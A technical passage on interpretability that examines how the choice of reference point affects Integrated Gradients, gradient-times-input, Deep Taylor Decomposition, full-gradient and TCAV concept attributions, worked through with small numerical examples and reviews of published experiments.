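computed pixel by pixel, gradient times input becomes g(x + m) = ŝ. Adding m to the input while the reference stays at zero has the same effect as moving the reference to −m, so this is the freedom that the linear formula for IG already gave us. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues chose a hand-drawn cat for ŝ and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. A cat appeared in the maps of gradient times input, of IG from both references and of Deep Taylor Decomposition with a zero reference. Anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit. The researchers worry more about audio and language models, where people cannot check an explanation by eye.

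### Moving the reference with the data

The obvious reply is that the reference is an input too, so it should move when the inputs do. Suppose f₂ explains x + m from the reference x′ + m. Then

IGᵢ = (xᵢ + mᵢ − x′ᵢ − mᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f₂/∂xᵢ (x′ + m + α(x − x′)) dα

The two mᵢ cancel in the distance between the input and the baseline. The gradient of f₂ at any point p + m equals the gradient of f₁ at p, so the integral is also unchanged. IG therefore stays the same for both linear and nonlinear networks, whether the shift is uniform or has a pattern such as a checkerboard or a cat.

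Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state a more general version as an axiom, affine scale invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same when a coordinate is rescaled as well as shifted, provided that the input, the reference and the model are converted together. For example, if a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, adapting it to Celsius should not change its attributions. Plain gradients do change, because a degree Celsius is a larger step than a degree Fahrenheit. Gradient times input is unaffected by the rescaling but changes with the shift. Among methods that average gradients along a path on which no coordinate reverses direction, only IG both satisfies the axiom and treats interchangeable inputs alike.

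*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) tests this reply experimentally. Tan objected that the original comparison "lacks fairness" because the black reference moved with the data and the zero reference did not. Moving the zero reference by the same uniform amount recovered the original map. A cross-shaped shift did not, and Tan concluded that such a shift produces an entirely new model whose explanations cannot be converted back. The derivation above contradicts this conclusion. If the inputs and the reference are shifted by the same cross and the biases are adjusted for it, the maps must agree, so the mismatch must come from how the experiment was run. Tan's supporting argument compares the networks only on images with one value at every pixel, which excludes the matching reference for the shifted network, an image with a cross in it.

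For IG, then, the experiment exposes a mistake by the user, who keeps the same numbers for the reference even though their meaning has changed. Both zero-reference maps are correct, but one compares the digit with a black picture and the other compares it with a white one. I would not defend gradient times input in the same way, because its zero is part of the formula and the user cannot change it.

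Gradient times input can be used safely only by someone who recodes the data so that zero is the intended reference.

The objection still matters in practice because a user may receive a network and its data without knowing how someone prepared them. The number that stands for black is easy to find, but an unknown shift in sensor readings or audio features is much harder to recover because no value looks empty. Describing the reference as a thing, such as "a black picture", is therefore safer than describing it as a number. Input invariance also doesn't determine which reference to choose. A black picture, a white picture and the average picture all satisfy it if they are shifted with the data, yet their maps can differ. Researchers still treat the property as desirable. For example, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that its explanations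 have it.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues suggest normalizing the data before computing attributions. Centering the data by subtracting the dataset mean removes any constant shift, because the mean shifts by m too, and it makes the zero reference equal to the average input. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) compared ways of scaling simulated data. Without centering, methods with a zero reference became less accurate and less stable as the simulated effects grew more complex. Most methods agreed when the data were centered. Some of that agreement is expected, because centering gives the zero-reference methods the same reference as methods that compare with an average.

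### A reference at every neuron

PatternAttribution passed every test without anyone adjusting its reference by hand. It is a version of Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) based on a standard approximation from calculus in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. If x̃ is a point near x where the output is zero, then f(x) is roughly the sum, over all pixels i, of the slope of f at x̃ along pixel i times (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). Each term can serve as that pixel's attribution. The reference is x̃, called the root point. For a photograph of a building, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred out.

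Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so the method works backward from the output one neuron at a time. Each neuron has its own root point x₀ and divides the attribution it receives, R, among its inputs. Leaving out the bias, with w·x₀ = 0, input i gets

wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) / (w·x) × R

Take a neuron with weights (1, −1) and inputs (3, 2), so that its output is 1, and let R also be 1. The root point (0, 0) attributes +3 and −2 to the inputs. The root point nearest to the input, (2.5, 2.5), attributes 0.5 to each. Both pairs add up to 1. Montavon and colleagues choose the root based on the range of possible inputs. They use the nearest root if inputs can be any number, and a root within the permitted range for pixels or for activations that cannot be negative.

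Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, proposed learning the root point from data instead. They divide an input into a signal, which varies with the neuron's output y, and a distractor, which the neuron has to cancel. In their example, the data are x = y(1, 0) + ε(1, 1), where ε is unrelated to y. The second input contains only the distractor, and the weights (1, −1) recover y by subtracting it. The direction in which the data vary with the output is the pattern, which for a linear neuron is

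a = cov[x, y] / σ²

where cov[x, y] lists the covariance of each input with the output and σ² is the variance of the output. PatternAttribution then uses the root point x₀ = x − a(w·x). Here a is (1, 0), so for the inputs (3, 2) the root point is (2, 2), which is exactly the distractor. The first input gets 1 and the second gets 0.

Whether 0 is the right score for the second input depends on what the score is meant to measure. This input carries no information about y, but the neuron uses it, and setting it to zero would change the output from 1 to 3.

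Covariances depend only on deviations from the mean, so adding a constant m to the data leaves the pattern a unchanged. The difference between the input and the root point is a times the output, and it also stays the same. The root point therefore moves by m with the data. The reply recommends that IG users make this shift to their reference point themselves.

This argument is exact for the linear pattern. For ReLU neurons, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues use another formula, whose numerator is

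E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]

Here E₊ averages over the inputs that make the neuron positive, and E averages over all inputs. Adding m to x adds m(E₊[y] − E[y]) to the numerator. This term is zero only if the neuron is always positive, so the pattern can change with the shift. The MNIST test would still produce identical maps if the researchers estimated the patterns once and used them for both networks. The difference from the linear pattern matters because the linear pattern did poorly on VGG-16, a deep image classifier. When the researchers blanked out patches of an image in order of attribution, the classifier's confidence fell fastest with the ReLU version, and the linear version did worse than a zero root point.

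Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined how much the theory restricts the choice of root points. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and the Taylor formula is guaranteed to hold only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted region. If the root points stay constant near the input, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the reference, plus a constant term. If they vary with the input, their rate of change enters the attributions, and a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation. "A theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient," they write. PatternAttribution's root points do vary with the input, so it has to be justified by the account of signal and distractor rather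 than by Taylor's theorem.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked the root points that common rules select, using a small random network with three layers and 1,000 random inputs. None of the rules kept all root points in the same region as the input. With the gamma rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary but not sufficient for being in the same region. In addition, 13.85% of root points gave exactly the same output as the input, so comparing the two cannot explain the output. An untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but it can't establish how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

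Sixt and Landgraf trained a model to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, then explained its answers with a rule that keeps root points non-negative. The maps highlighted the right objects but looked the same when the researchers asked for an explanation of a wrong answer.

### Shifting the activations inside a network

Shifting the input by a constant leaves most concept attributions unchanged if the first-layer biases are corrected for the shift. Every hidden activation then stays the same, and so do the CAVs, the conceptual sensitivities, gradient times activation, and IG from an all-zero activation. IG can change when its reference is the activation of a particular input, such as a black image, unless that input is shifted with the data.

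We can also shift the hidden layer itself. Suppose we add a constant vector t to the activation z at the chosen layer. If the next layer computes Wz + b, we can change its bias to b − Wt to keep the network's output the same for every input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), which studies parameter changes that preserve a network's function, describes the experiment of Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues as an input-side analogue of such changes. The hidden shift changes only the parameters, since the input images stay the same.

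Adding a constant t to every activation z doesn't change a concept direction v computed as the difference between two average activations, because t cancels. The slopes don't change either. But the amount of the concept, v·z, becomes v·z + v·t, so gradient times activation changes by the slope times v·t.

Centering is the most common shift of this kind. In the zebra example, pictures A and B have the mean coordinates (2, 1.5). Subtracting the mean moves picture A from (3, 1) to (1, −0.5), and the corrected readout is

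s = 2c₁ − c₂ + 3

The output for picture A is still 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5. Gradient times activation, however, changes from +6 for stripes and −1 for spots to +2 and +0.5. These are the attributions we would get from the original network with the dataset mean as the reference. In general, if μᵢ is the mean of concept coordinate i, centering turns gradient times activation into

Gᵢ = (cᵢ − μᵢ) × ∂s/∂cᵢ

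Likewise, IG with a zero baseline on the centered activations equals IG with the mean as the baseline on the original activations, even when the readout is nonlinear. This follows from the substitution we used for inputs.

The original and the centered network give the same output for the same input, so implementation invariance applies to them, unlike the two MNIST networks. Scores with a fixed zero reference in a hidden layer violate it. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey class a method that weights the activation maps of a chosen layer as conditionally invariant. They reserve strict invariance for methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs.

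Moving the hidden reference by t restores the attributions, as it does for inputs, but we have to know which state the reference represented. After a ReLU, zero means that a neuron is inactive, and "all neurons inactive" still describes the same state after the shift. Zero has no such meaning in layers that end in a plain weighted sum, but the mean activation is meaningful in any layer and moves with the activations. Some shifts are harder to undo, and normalization layers in transformers complicate the correction.

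The method used to find the concepts can also determine the reference point. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean activation first, so an image whose concept coordinates are all zero has the mean activation. Non-negative matrix factorization, the method Fel and colleagues favor, subtracts nothing, so zero coordinates mean a zero activation. Two analysts could therefore both report a zero reference for the same layer of the same network but be using different reference activations.

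## What changes when the model is nonlinear?

With a linear readout, the reference cancels when we subtract one picture's attributions from another's. Only some nonlinear readouts prevent this, and we can see which by working through small readouts by hand.

### Saturation

A function saturates when it levels off, so that a larger input hardly raises the output any further. Suppose a zebra score depends only on the amount of stripes, c:

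s = 1 − e^(−c)

For a picture with c = 4, the output is 0.982 and the slope is only 0.018. Conceptual sensitivity is therefore 0.018 and gradient times activation is 0.07, even though removing the stripes would reduce the output to 0. IG from zero gives 0.982, because completeness requires the attribution of a single coordinate to equal s(c) − s(c′).

This remedy depends heavily on the reference. By the same formula, the attribution falls to 0.35 when c′ = 1, to 0.12 when c′ = 2, and to 0.01 when c′ = 3.5. IG avoids the problem of saturation only if the path starts before the function levels off, and a reference close to the input may already be past that point. The score of 0.01 is still correct, because a picture with 3.5 units of stripes has almost the same output as one with 4, which leaves almost no difference to attribute to the stripes.

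This readout predicts that a deep network's output may level off well before the path reaches the input, and that IG will then draw its scores from the early, steep part. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, using 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. They tracked the raw class score from an all-zero input to the photograph and split each path where the output had completed 90% of its change. They then computed the IG integral separately for the steep part before the split and the flat part after it.

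| Network | Position of the cut (0 = reference, 1 = photograph) | Size of flat-part scores relative to steep-part scores | Cosine similarity of full IG to the flat part | Cosine similarity of full IG to the steep part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The output leveled off early, but the flat part dominated the scores. The one-concept readout can't show this because, with a single coordinate, a flat output means a zero slope. With many coordinates, the output can be flat because large slopes of opposite sign cancel. For example, the readout s = c₁ − c₂ stays at zero from (0, 0) to (1, 1), yet IG assigns +1 to c₁ and −1 to c₂. Completeness requires the flat part's attributions to sum to only 10% of the total change, but individual attributions can still be large.

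We can also read the table as a comparison of two references, because the integral over the flat part equals the IG score with the picture at the cut, a faded copy of the photograph, as the reference. In Inception-v3, the all-zero input and the faded copy therefore gave fairly similar maps, with a cosine of 0.88, although the output changed ten times as much starting from the all-zero input.

Miglani and colleagues consider the steep part the better explanation. They set pixels to zero in order of their scores, starting with either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels, and measured the gap between the output's responses. For Inception-v3, this gap was 0.28 with the steep part's scores, 0.25 with full IG and 0.16 with the flat part's. But setting pixels to zero uses the same reference as the path, so we learn little from the test about other references. Dropping the flat part also means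 that the remaining scores explain the faded copy rather than the photograph.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) measured the output along the path from a black image to each of 100 ImageNet photographs. On average, the output was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. Their method divides the change in output at each step among the pixels, so steps where the output is level contribute almost nothing. But the weights are never negative, so the method cannot give two pixels opposite signs at the same step.

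A long plateau may also explain why IG sometimes has no advantage over a single gradient. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found that IG performed about as well as gradient times input on a Swin Transformer, an image classifier. Its explanation is that most of the evenly spaced points on the path fall on the plateau, where the gradients resemble the one at the input.

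Attributions also depend on which output we explain. If we explain a probability p instead of a raw score, the gradient of the raw score is multiplied by p(1 − p), as Miglani and colleagues point out. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the probability saturates when the prediction is confident, even if the raw score doesn't.

### Additive models

Saturation makes scores depend on the reference in a more complicated way than in a linear model, but it doesn't by itself stop the reference from canceling between two pictures. Consider any additive model, in which each concept has its own function, however curved:

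s(c) = f₁(c₁) + … + fₖ(cₖ)

The slope in cᵢ depends on cᵢ alone. Integrating it from c′ᵢ to cᵢ gives

IGᵢ(c, c′) = fᵢ(cᵢ) − fᵢ(c′ᵢ)

The reference again subtracts a constant from each concept's score, so the difference between pictures A and B is fᵢ(cᵢᴬ) − fᵢ(cᵢᴮ) for every reference. For example, let s = c₁² − c₂, with the same two pictures, A at (3, 1) and B at (1, 2). With the reference at (0, 0), stripes score 9 in picture A and 1 in picture B, a difference of 8. With the reference at (2.5, 4), they score 2.75 and −5.25, which is also a difference of 8.

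Gradient times activation behaves worse here. Its slope for stripes is 6 in picture A and 2 in picture B, so if we measure the amount of stripes from a reference value r, the difference between the pictures is

6(3 − r) − 2(1 − r) = 16 − 4r

This is 16 for r = 0 and 6 for r = 2.5, so curvature alone is enough to stop the reference from canceling in gradient times activation.

Curvature also changes the average score over the dataset. With a linear readout, the average IG score was zero when the reference was the dataset mean. In this example, the mean amount of stripes is 2, and the scores from that reference are 9 − 4 = 5 and 1 − 4 = −3, which average +1. The standard deviation of the scores still doesn't depend on the reference.

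The converse holds too: if the reference always cancels in IG, the model must be additive. Suppose that, for every concept i, the difference between any two inputs' scores is the same from all references. Fix some point o and write gᵢ(c) for IGᵢ(c, o). Now take c and r as the two inputs, and use r and o as the two references:

IGᵢ(c, r) − IGᵢ(r, r) = IGᵢ(c, o) − IGᵢ(r, o)

Since IGᵢ(r, r) is zero, IGᵢ(c, r) = gᵢ(c) − gᵢ(r). If c and r have the same i-th coordinate, the distance in that coordinate is zero, so IGᵢ(c, r) is zero and gᵢ(c) = gᵢ(r). This means that gᵢ depends only on cᵢ. By completeness,

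s(c) = s(o) + g₁(c₁) + … + gₖ(cₖ)

which is an additive model. What stops the reference from canceling in IG is therefore interaction between concepts, and not curvature.

The result also holds for one concept at a time. If the reference always cancels for stripes, the same steps give IG₁(c, r) = g₁(c₁) − g₁(r₁). When c and r differ only in stripes, IG₁ equals the entire change in output by completeness, so s(c) − g₁(c₁) cannot depend on the amount of stripes. The readout therefore has a separate term for stripes, even if the other concepts interact with each other.

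The theorem applies to any readout for which IG is complete, so it gives a simple test for whether a concept interacts with others in a deep network. The test is to compute the difference between two inputs' scores with each of two references. If the difference changes by more than numerical error, the concept interacts with others. Finding no change for a few pairs of inputs doesn't rule out interaction elsewhere.

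A network trained on additive data may not be exactly additive. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, trained ReLU networks on 10,000 noisy samples of a sum of five one-variable functions, including a cube and an exponential. They compared IG with Baseline Shapley, which computes Shapley values by setting absent features to their reference values. The two methods give identical attributions in an additive model, and their attributions differed only slightly in the trained networks. This is consistent with the networks being nearly additive but doesn't prove that they were, because the methods also give identical attributions for some interactions, including simple products. Feng and colleagues used a single reference, so they did not test the cancellation.

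### A product of two concepts

A product is the simplest interaction, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) uses one as its prototype. Suppose a zebra score requires both stripes, c₁, and a horse-like body, c₂:

s = c₁c₂

Feng and colleagues derive the IG scores for products of any length. With two factors, they are

IG₁ = (c₁ − c′₁)(c₂ + c′₂)/2

IG₂ = (c₂ − c′₂)(c₁ + c′₁)/2

In each formula, the reference now multiplies the coordinates of the input instead of appearing in a separate term. The next table gives the attributions for the inputs (2, 3) and (1, 1), whose outputs are 6 and 1. Each cell in the last three columns lists the value for stripes first, then the value for body shape.

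| Reference | Output at the reference | Scores for (2, 3) | Scores for (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5, 4.5 | 0, 1 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

From (0, 0), stripes and body shape contribute equally to the output of 6, but from (1, 0), where the output is also zero, body shape contributes three times as much as stripes. Each of the three pairs in the last column adds up to 5, the amount by which (2, 3) outscores (1, 1), but they divide it differently. Subtracting two pictures' scores computed from some third point therefore may not give the same explanation of why one outscores the other as comparing them directly, although the two methods agree when the readout is additive.

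To see where the change comes from, measure the coordinates from the reference. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from (1, 0), so that c₁ = 1 + d₁ and c₂ = d₂. The readout becomes

s = d₂ + d₁d₂

At (2, 3), the distances are 1 and 3, so d₂ and d₁d₂ both equal 3. IG gives all of d₂ to body shape and splits d₁d₂ equally, so body shape gets 4.5 and the other concept gets 1.5. When the reference is (0, 0), the readout has only the shared term, which IG splits into 3 and 3. Moving the reference therefore changes how much of the output depends on one concept alone and how much the concepts share.

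Deng, Zou and colleagues prove the general rule in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) using a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of such terms. IG gives each concept all the terms that contain only that concept, including squares and cubes. It divides each shared term in proportion to the exponents, so concept 1 gets two-thirds of d₁²d₂ and concept 2 gets one-third. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG is the only method that divides terms measured from the reference in this way and also satisfies a continuity condition.

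Whether concepts interact depends on the directions we choose to describe them. Rotate the two directions by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is u = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and the other is v = (c₁ − c₂)/√2. The same readout is then

s = u²/2 − v²/2

which is additive. An analyst who uses u and v can subtract one picture's scores from another's without worrying about the reference, although the network hasn't changed. People might find "stripes plus body shape" harder to understand than the two original concepts, of course. A different way of estimating concept directions could nonetheless make scores from the same layer more or less dependent on the reference.

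Interactions can also hide a concept's influence completely. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* describes a case in which IG gives both features of the input (1, 1) a score of zero from the reference (0, 0), even though both matter. The readout s = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ produces the same scores. It equals 1 if exactly one concept is present and 0 if both or neither are. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each concept first raises the output and then lowers it by the same amount. From the reference (0, 1), the scores are −1 and 0, and from (1, 0) they are 0 and −1. A score of zero from a single reference is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a concept.

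Based on the product example, we should expect the reference to affect even comparisons between two inputs when concepts interact in a deep network. Some interaction is likely in practice, since passing even a linear score through a sigmoid produces it. The size of the effect has to be measured because it depends on how strongly the concepts interact in a trained readout, which the formulas don't determine.

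### ReLU networks without biases

A ReLU network with no biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, is a special case in which IG from zero becomes very simple. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every weighted sum by α, and ReLU passes the factor on. The output therefore satisfies

F(αx) = αF(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to x shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from zero to the input, so IG from zero equals gradient times input.

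*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves a more general version. If F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for some k ≥ 1, IG from a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by k. The product s = c₁c₂ has k = 2. At (2, 3), its slopes are 3 and 2, so gradient times activation is 6 for each concept. Dividing by k gives each concept its IG score of 3.

Hesse and colleagues also trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. In the networks with biases, gradient times input differed from IG by an average of 79% in AlexNet, 98% in VGG-16 and 94% in ResNet-50. Without biases, the differences were 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%, and they attribute the remaining differences to the numerical approximation of IG. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. The share of images with the correct label among the top five predictions fell from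 79.2% to 78.5% in AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% in VGG-16, and from 92.6% to 91.1% in ResNet-50.

With biases, a network's slopes can change along a straight path from the origin. Each ReLU's slope changes at a kink, where its weighted sum plus its bias is zero. Without biases, every weighted sum keeps its sign along the path, so the path never crosses a kink. A bias moves the kink away from the origin, so the path can cross it. In the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the path from zero to x = 2 crosses a kink at x = 1, so gradient times input and IG disagree at x = 2.

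A ReLU network without biases cannot saturate on a path from zero, because its output grows in proportion to α. Apart from its biases, VGG-19 consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, all of which preserve this proportionality. The leveling off that Miglani and colleagues observed in it must therefore come from its biases.

The equality also requires the reference to be zero. A readout that takes the smaller of two concept coordinates, min(c₁, c₂), needs no biases, since it equals c₁ − ReLU(c₁ − c₂). Sundararajan and colleagues use this function with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), for which IG and gradient times activation both give 1 and 0. From the reference (2, 0), IG gives −0.5 and 1.5, even though the output there is also zero. On that path c₂ is smaller for the first half and c₁ for the second, so IG counts only half of each coordinate's change. *IG2* (2024) gives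 a similar example using the larger of two coordinates, where a new reference and a curved path together give the smaller coordinate a nonzero score.

Removing biases means that attributions with a zero reference take little compute, but it doesn't show that zero is the right choice. Hesse and colleagues list the fixed zero reference among the limitations of their method, because features with values near zero tend to receive low scores. For concept attributions, only the readout has to be free of biases, not the earlier layers. But a readout is free of biases only for one choice of zero, since centering the activations adds a bias to the next layer.

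### Why one score per coordinate is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that biases cause trouble for every method that gives each coordinate a single score. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so within each region of its input space it computes w·x + b for some weights w and some constant b. They ask for two properties:

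- Weak dependence: all inputs in the same region receive the same scores, which depend only on that region's w and b.
- Completeness: one can compute the output from the scores and the input or, if the method uses a reference, compute the difference in outputs from the scores and positions of both points.

This form of completeness is looser than the one used so far because the scores don't have to add up to anything. Srinivas and Fleuret still prove that no method has both properties for all piecewise-linear models. With D coordinates, a region has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), but a method provides only D scores, so two different linear functions must share the same scores. Those functions have different outputs at some inputs in the region, so the scores and the input don't always determine the output. For example, a readout and the same readout with 10 added have identical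 slopes. The argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters, because otherwise a contrived code could pack two numbers into one.

The conflict concerns only cases where a path crosses from one region into another and biases change the constant. If the input and the reference lie in the same region, the constant cancels and the slopes determine the difference in outputs. If the network has no biases, the constant is zero in every region.

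Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the problem with a function of two coordinates and the reference (0, 0). Their function jumps at some points, so no ReLU network computes it, but the following readout has no jumps and gives the same attributions for their three inputs:

s = c₁ + 3c₂ + 2 ReLU(c₁ − 1) − 2 ReLU(c₂ − 1)

The slopes are 1 and 3 when both coordinates are below 1, and 3 and 1 when both are above 1.

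| Input | Slopes at the input | IG from (0, 0) | IG from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 | 9, 3 |

All three inputs lie in the same region, but with (0, 0) as the reference point, the ranking of the two coordinates reverses between the first input and the last. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counterintuitive, since the output is more sensitive to c₁ at all three. Their objection is fair if we want to know what a small change would do. But the scores correctly describe how the output rose from its value at (0, 0), because the path to (1.5, 1.5) runs mostly through the region where c₂ has the steeper slope. With (1, 1) as the reference point, the whole path lies in the upper region and the ranking follows the slopes. The readout is additive, so such reversals don't require interaction between the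 coordinates.

Weak dependence is also a strict requirement for an attribution. It rules out gradient times activation even in the linear zebra example, where the +6 for stripes depends on the 3 units of stripes in the picture. So part of the conflict is the familiar difference between sensitivities and attributions. The new part comes from the constant, because a list of D scores has no entry for it.

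Their way around the conflict is to give scores to the biases as well. For a ReLU network with biases b₁, b₂ and so on, they prove that

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

The proof treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which turns the network into one without biases. The full gradient consists of the slopes of the inputs and the terms for the biases. These stay constant within a region and, together with the input, determine the output exactly, so they have both properties. In the linear zebra example, the formula gives 6 to stripes, −1 to spots and 0.5 to the constant. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it gives 0 to the input, 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the bias inside the ReLU.

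Srinivas and Fleuret present this as a way to avoid choosing a reference, but the formula still measures inputs and biases from zero. At x = 0.5, the same network outputs 0.5. The input gets 0.5, the outer bias gets 1 and the inner bias gets −1. If we add 1 to the data and change the inner bias to 2 to compensate, the output stays the same, but the input gets 1.5 and the inner bias gets −2. As with gradient times input, a constant shift changes the input's attribution, but here the inner bias's attribution offsets the change. The full gradient accounts for the entire output, but the share it assigns to the concepts still depends on where zero is.

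It is also harder to read, because a deep network has a bias for every neuron. For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a single heat map, called FullGrad, by taking absolute values, rescaling them and summing over the layers. They acknowledge that this map cannot have both properties, since it again gives each pixel one score. In their test on VGG-16, blacking out the lowest-ranked pixels changed the output less with FullGrad's ranking than with those of IG and three other methods. On a task that turns a handwritten 8 into a 3, a version that kept the signs did better.

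### Where transformers depart from these models

The full-gradient formula relies on a network being linear within each region, but transformers also multiply and divide activations by one another. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) work out how this affects the sum of the input and bias terms, which should equal the output. For a product of two parts that each satisfy the formula, the sum is twice the output, just as gradient times activation gave 6 + 6 for a product of 6. For a quotient of two such parts, the sum is zero. It is also almost zero for LayerNorm, a step in most transformers that subtracts the mean from the activations and divides them by their standard deviation.

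Some methods restore the sum by changing how the gradient is computed, for example by treating the standard deviation in LayerNorm as a constant. In deletion tests on a vision transformer, this raised the average score of a FullGrad variant from 48.1 to 62.8. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking gets 26.9. Ordinary IG scored 36.6 and gradient times input 37.0. This near tie resembles the result on the Swin Transformer, but similar test scores don't show that the two methods produce the same attributions or that a plateau is the cause.

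LayerNorm also creates an extreme kind of saturation when the reference is an all-zero activation. Doubling all the activations doubles their standard deviation, so the normalized result hardly changes. To avoid dividing by zero, LayerNorm adds a small number ε to the variance. At a fraction α of the way from zero to an activation with standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.00001, the result has reached almost exactly α/√(α² + ε) of its full size. This is already 95% at α = 0.01, so nearly all the change happens in the first hundredth of the path. Mehri and colleagues approximate IG with 50 steps, so only the first step would overlap this part of the path. Attributions computed this coarsely would generally not add up to the difference in outputs, so the error is easy to detect by checking completeness.

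## Do concept gradients taken at a single point avoid the choice of reference?

Conceptual sensitivity needs no path from a reference, only a slope at the input's own activation. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the method for which Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs, uses only these slopes, so c′ does not appear in its formulas. However, it still needs a concept direction v, which has to be obtained separately.

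### From example images to a TCAV score

To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a contrast set, usually random photographs. The network turns both sets into activations at a chosen layer, and the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate them. The CAV is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. The analyst then computes the sensitivity S for many zebra pictures and counts how often it is positive:

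TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

A score of 0.8 means that a small step toward stripes would raise the network's zebra output for 80% of the pictures. The size of the slopes doesn't affect the score.

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random ones, so the method includes a significance test. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, against different batches of random images. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the published code instead compares the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images. For zebras, the test excluded a layer in which dots had scored high. In the layers that passed, stripes were always the most important concept.

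The best evidence for TCAV in the original paper comes from an experiment with a known answer. Kim and colleagues wrote captions such as "cab" into photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out what each one relied on. The networks recognized cabs mainly from the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed this pattern closely.

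### The contrast set is a reference

The role of the contrast set is easiest to see if we compute the direction as a difference of means instead of training a classifier. Let μ₊ be the average activation of the concept examples and μ₋ that of the contrast set, so that v points along μ₊ − μ₋. With a linear readout s(z) = w·z + b,

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = s(μ₊) − s(μ₋)

The conceptual sensitivity is therefore the output at the average concept example minus the output at the average contrast example, all divided by the length of μ₊ − μ₋. It does not depend on the input we set out to explain. This difference in outputs is also the sum of the IG scores of μ₊ with μ₋ as the reference.

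Take the zebra readout s = 2c₁ − c₂ + 0.5, where c₁ is stripes and c₂ is spots, and suppose the striped examples have the mean (3, 2), with an output of 4.5:

| Contrast set | Its mean | Output at its mean | μ₊ − μ₋ | Sensitivity to "stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | (1, 1) | 1.5 | (2, 1) | +1.34 |
| Spotted textures | (1, 5) | −2.5 | (2, −3) | +1.94 |
| Picket fences | (2.5, 0) | 5.5 | (0.5, 2) | −0.49 |

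Fences are nearly as stripy as the examples but have no spots, so the last direction points mostly toward spots. Its sensitivity is therefore negative, even though the network and the striped pictures are unchanged.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derive the mean and spread of such directions and warn that the directions can depend strongly on a "rather arbitrary" set of non-concept examples. They also prove that the direction stays essentially the same if one instead subtracts the average of both sets together, which changes only the length, or uses a ridge classifier, which penalizes large weights, with a strong penalty. To show the risk, they manipulate a CAV to push the sensitivities of chosen classes toward chosen signs. Their attack works on vectors in activation space, so it doesn't show that a set of real pictures could have the same effect.

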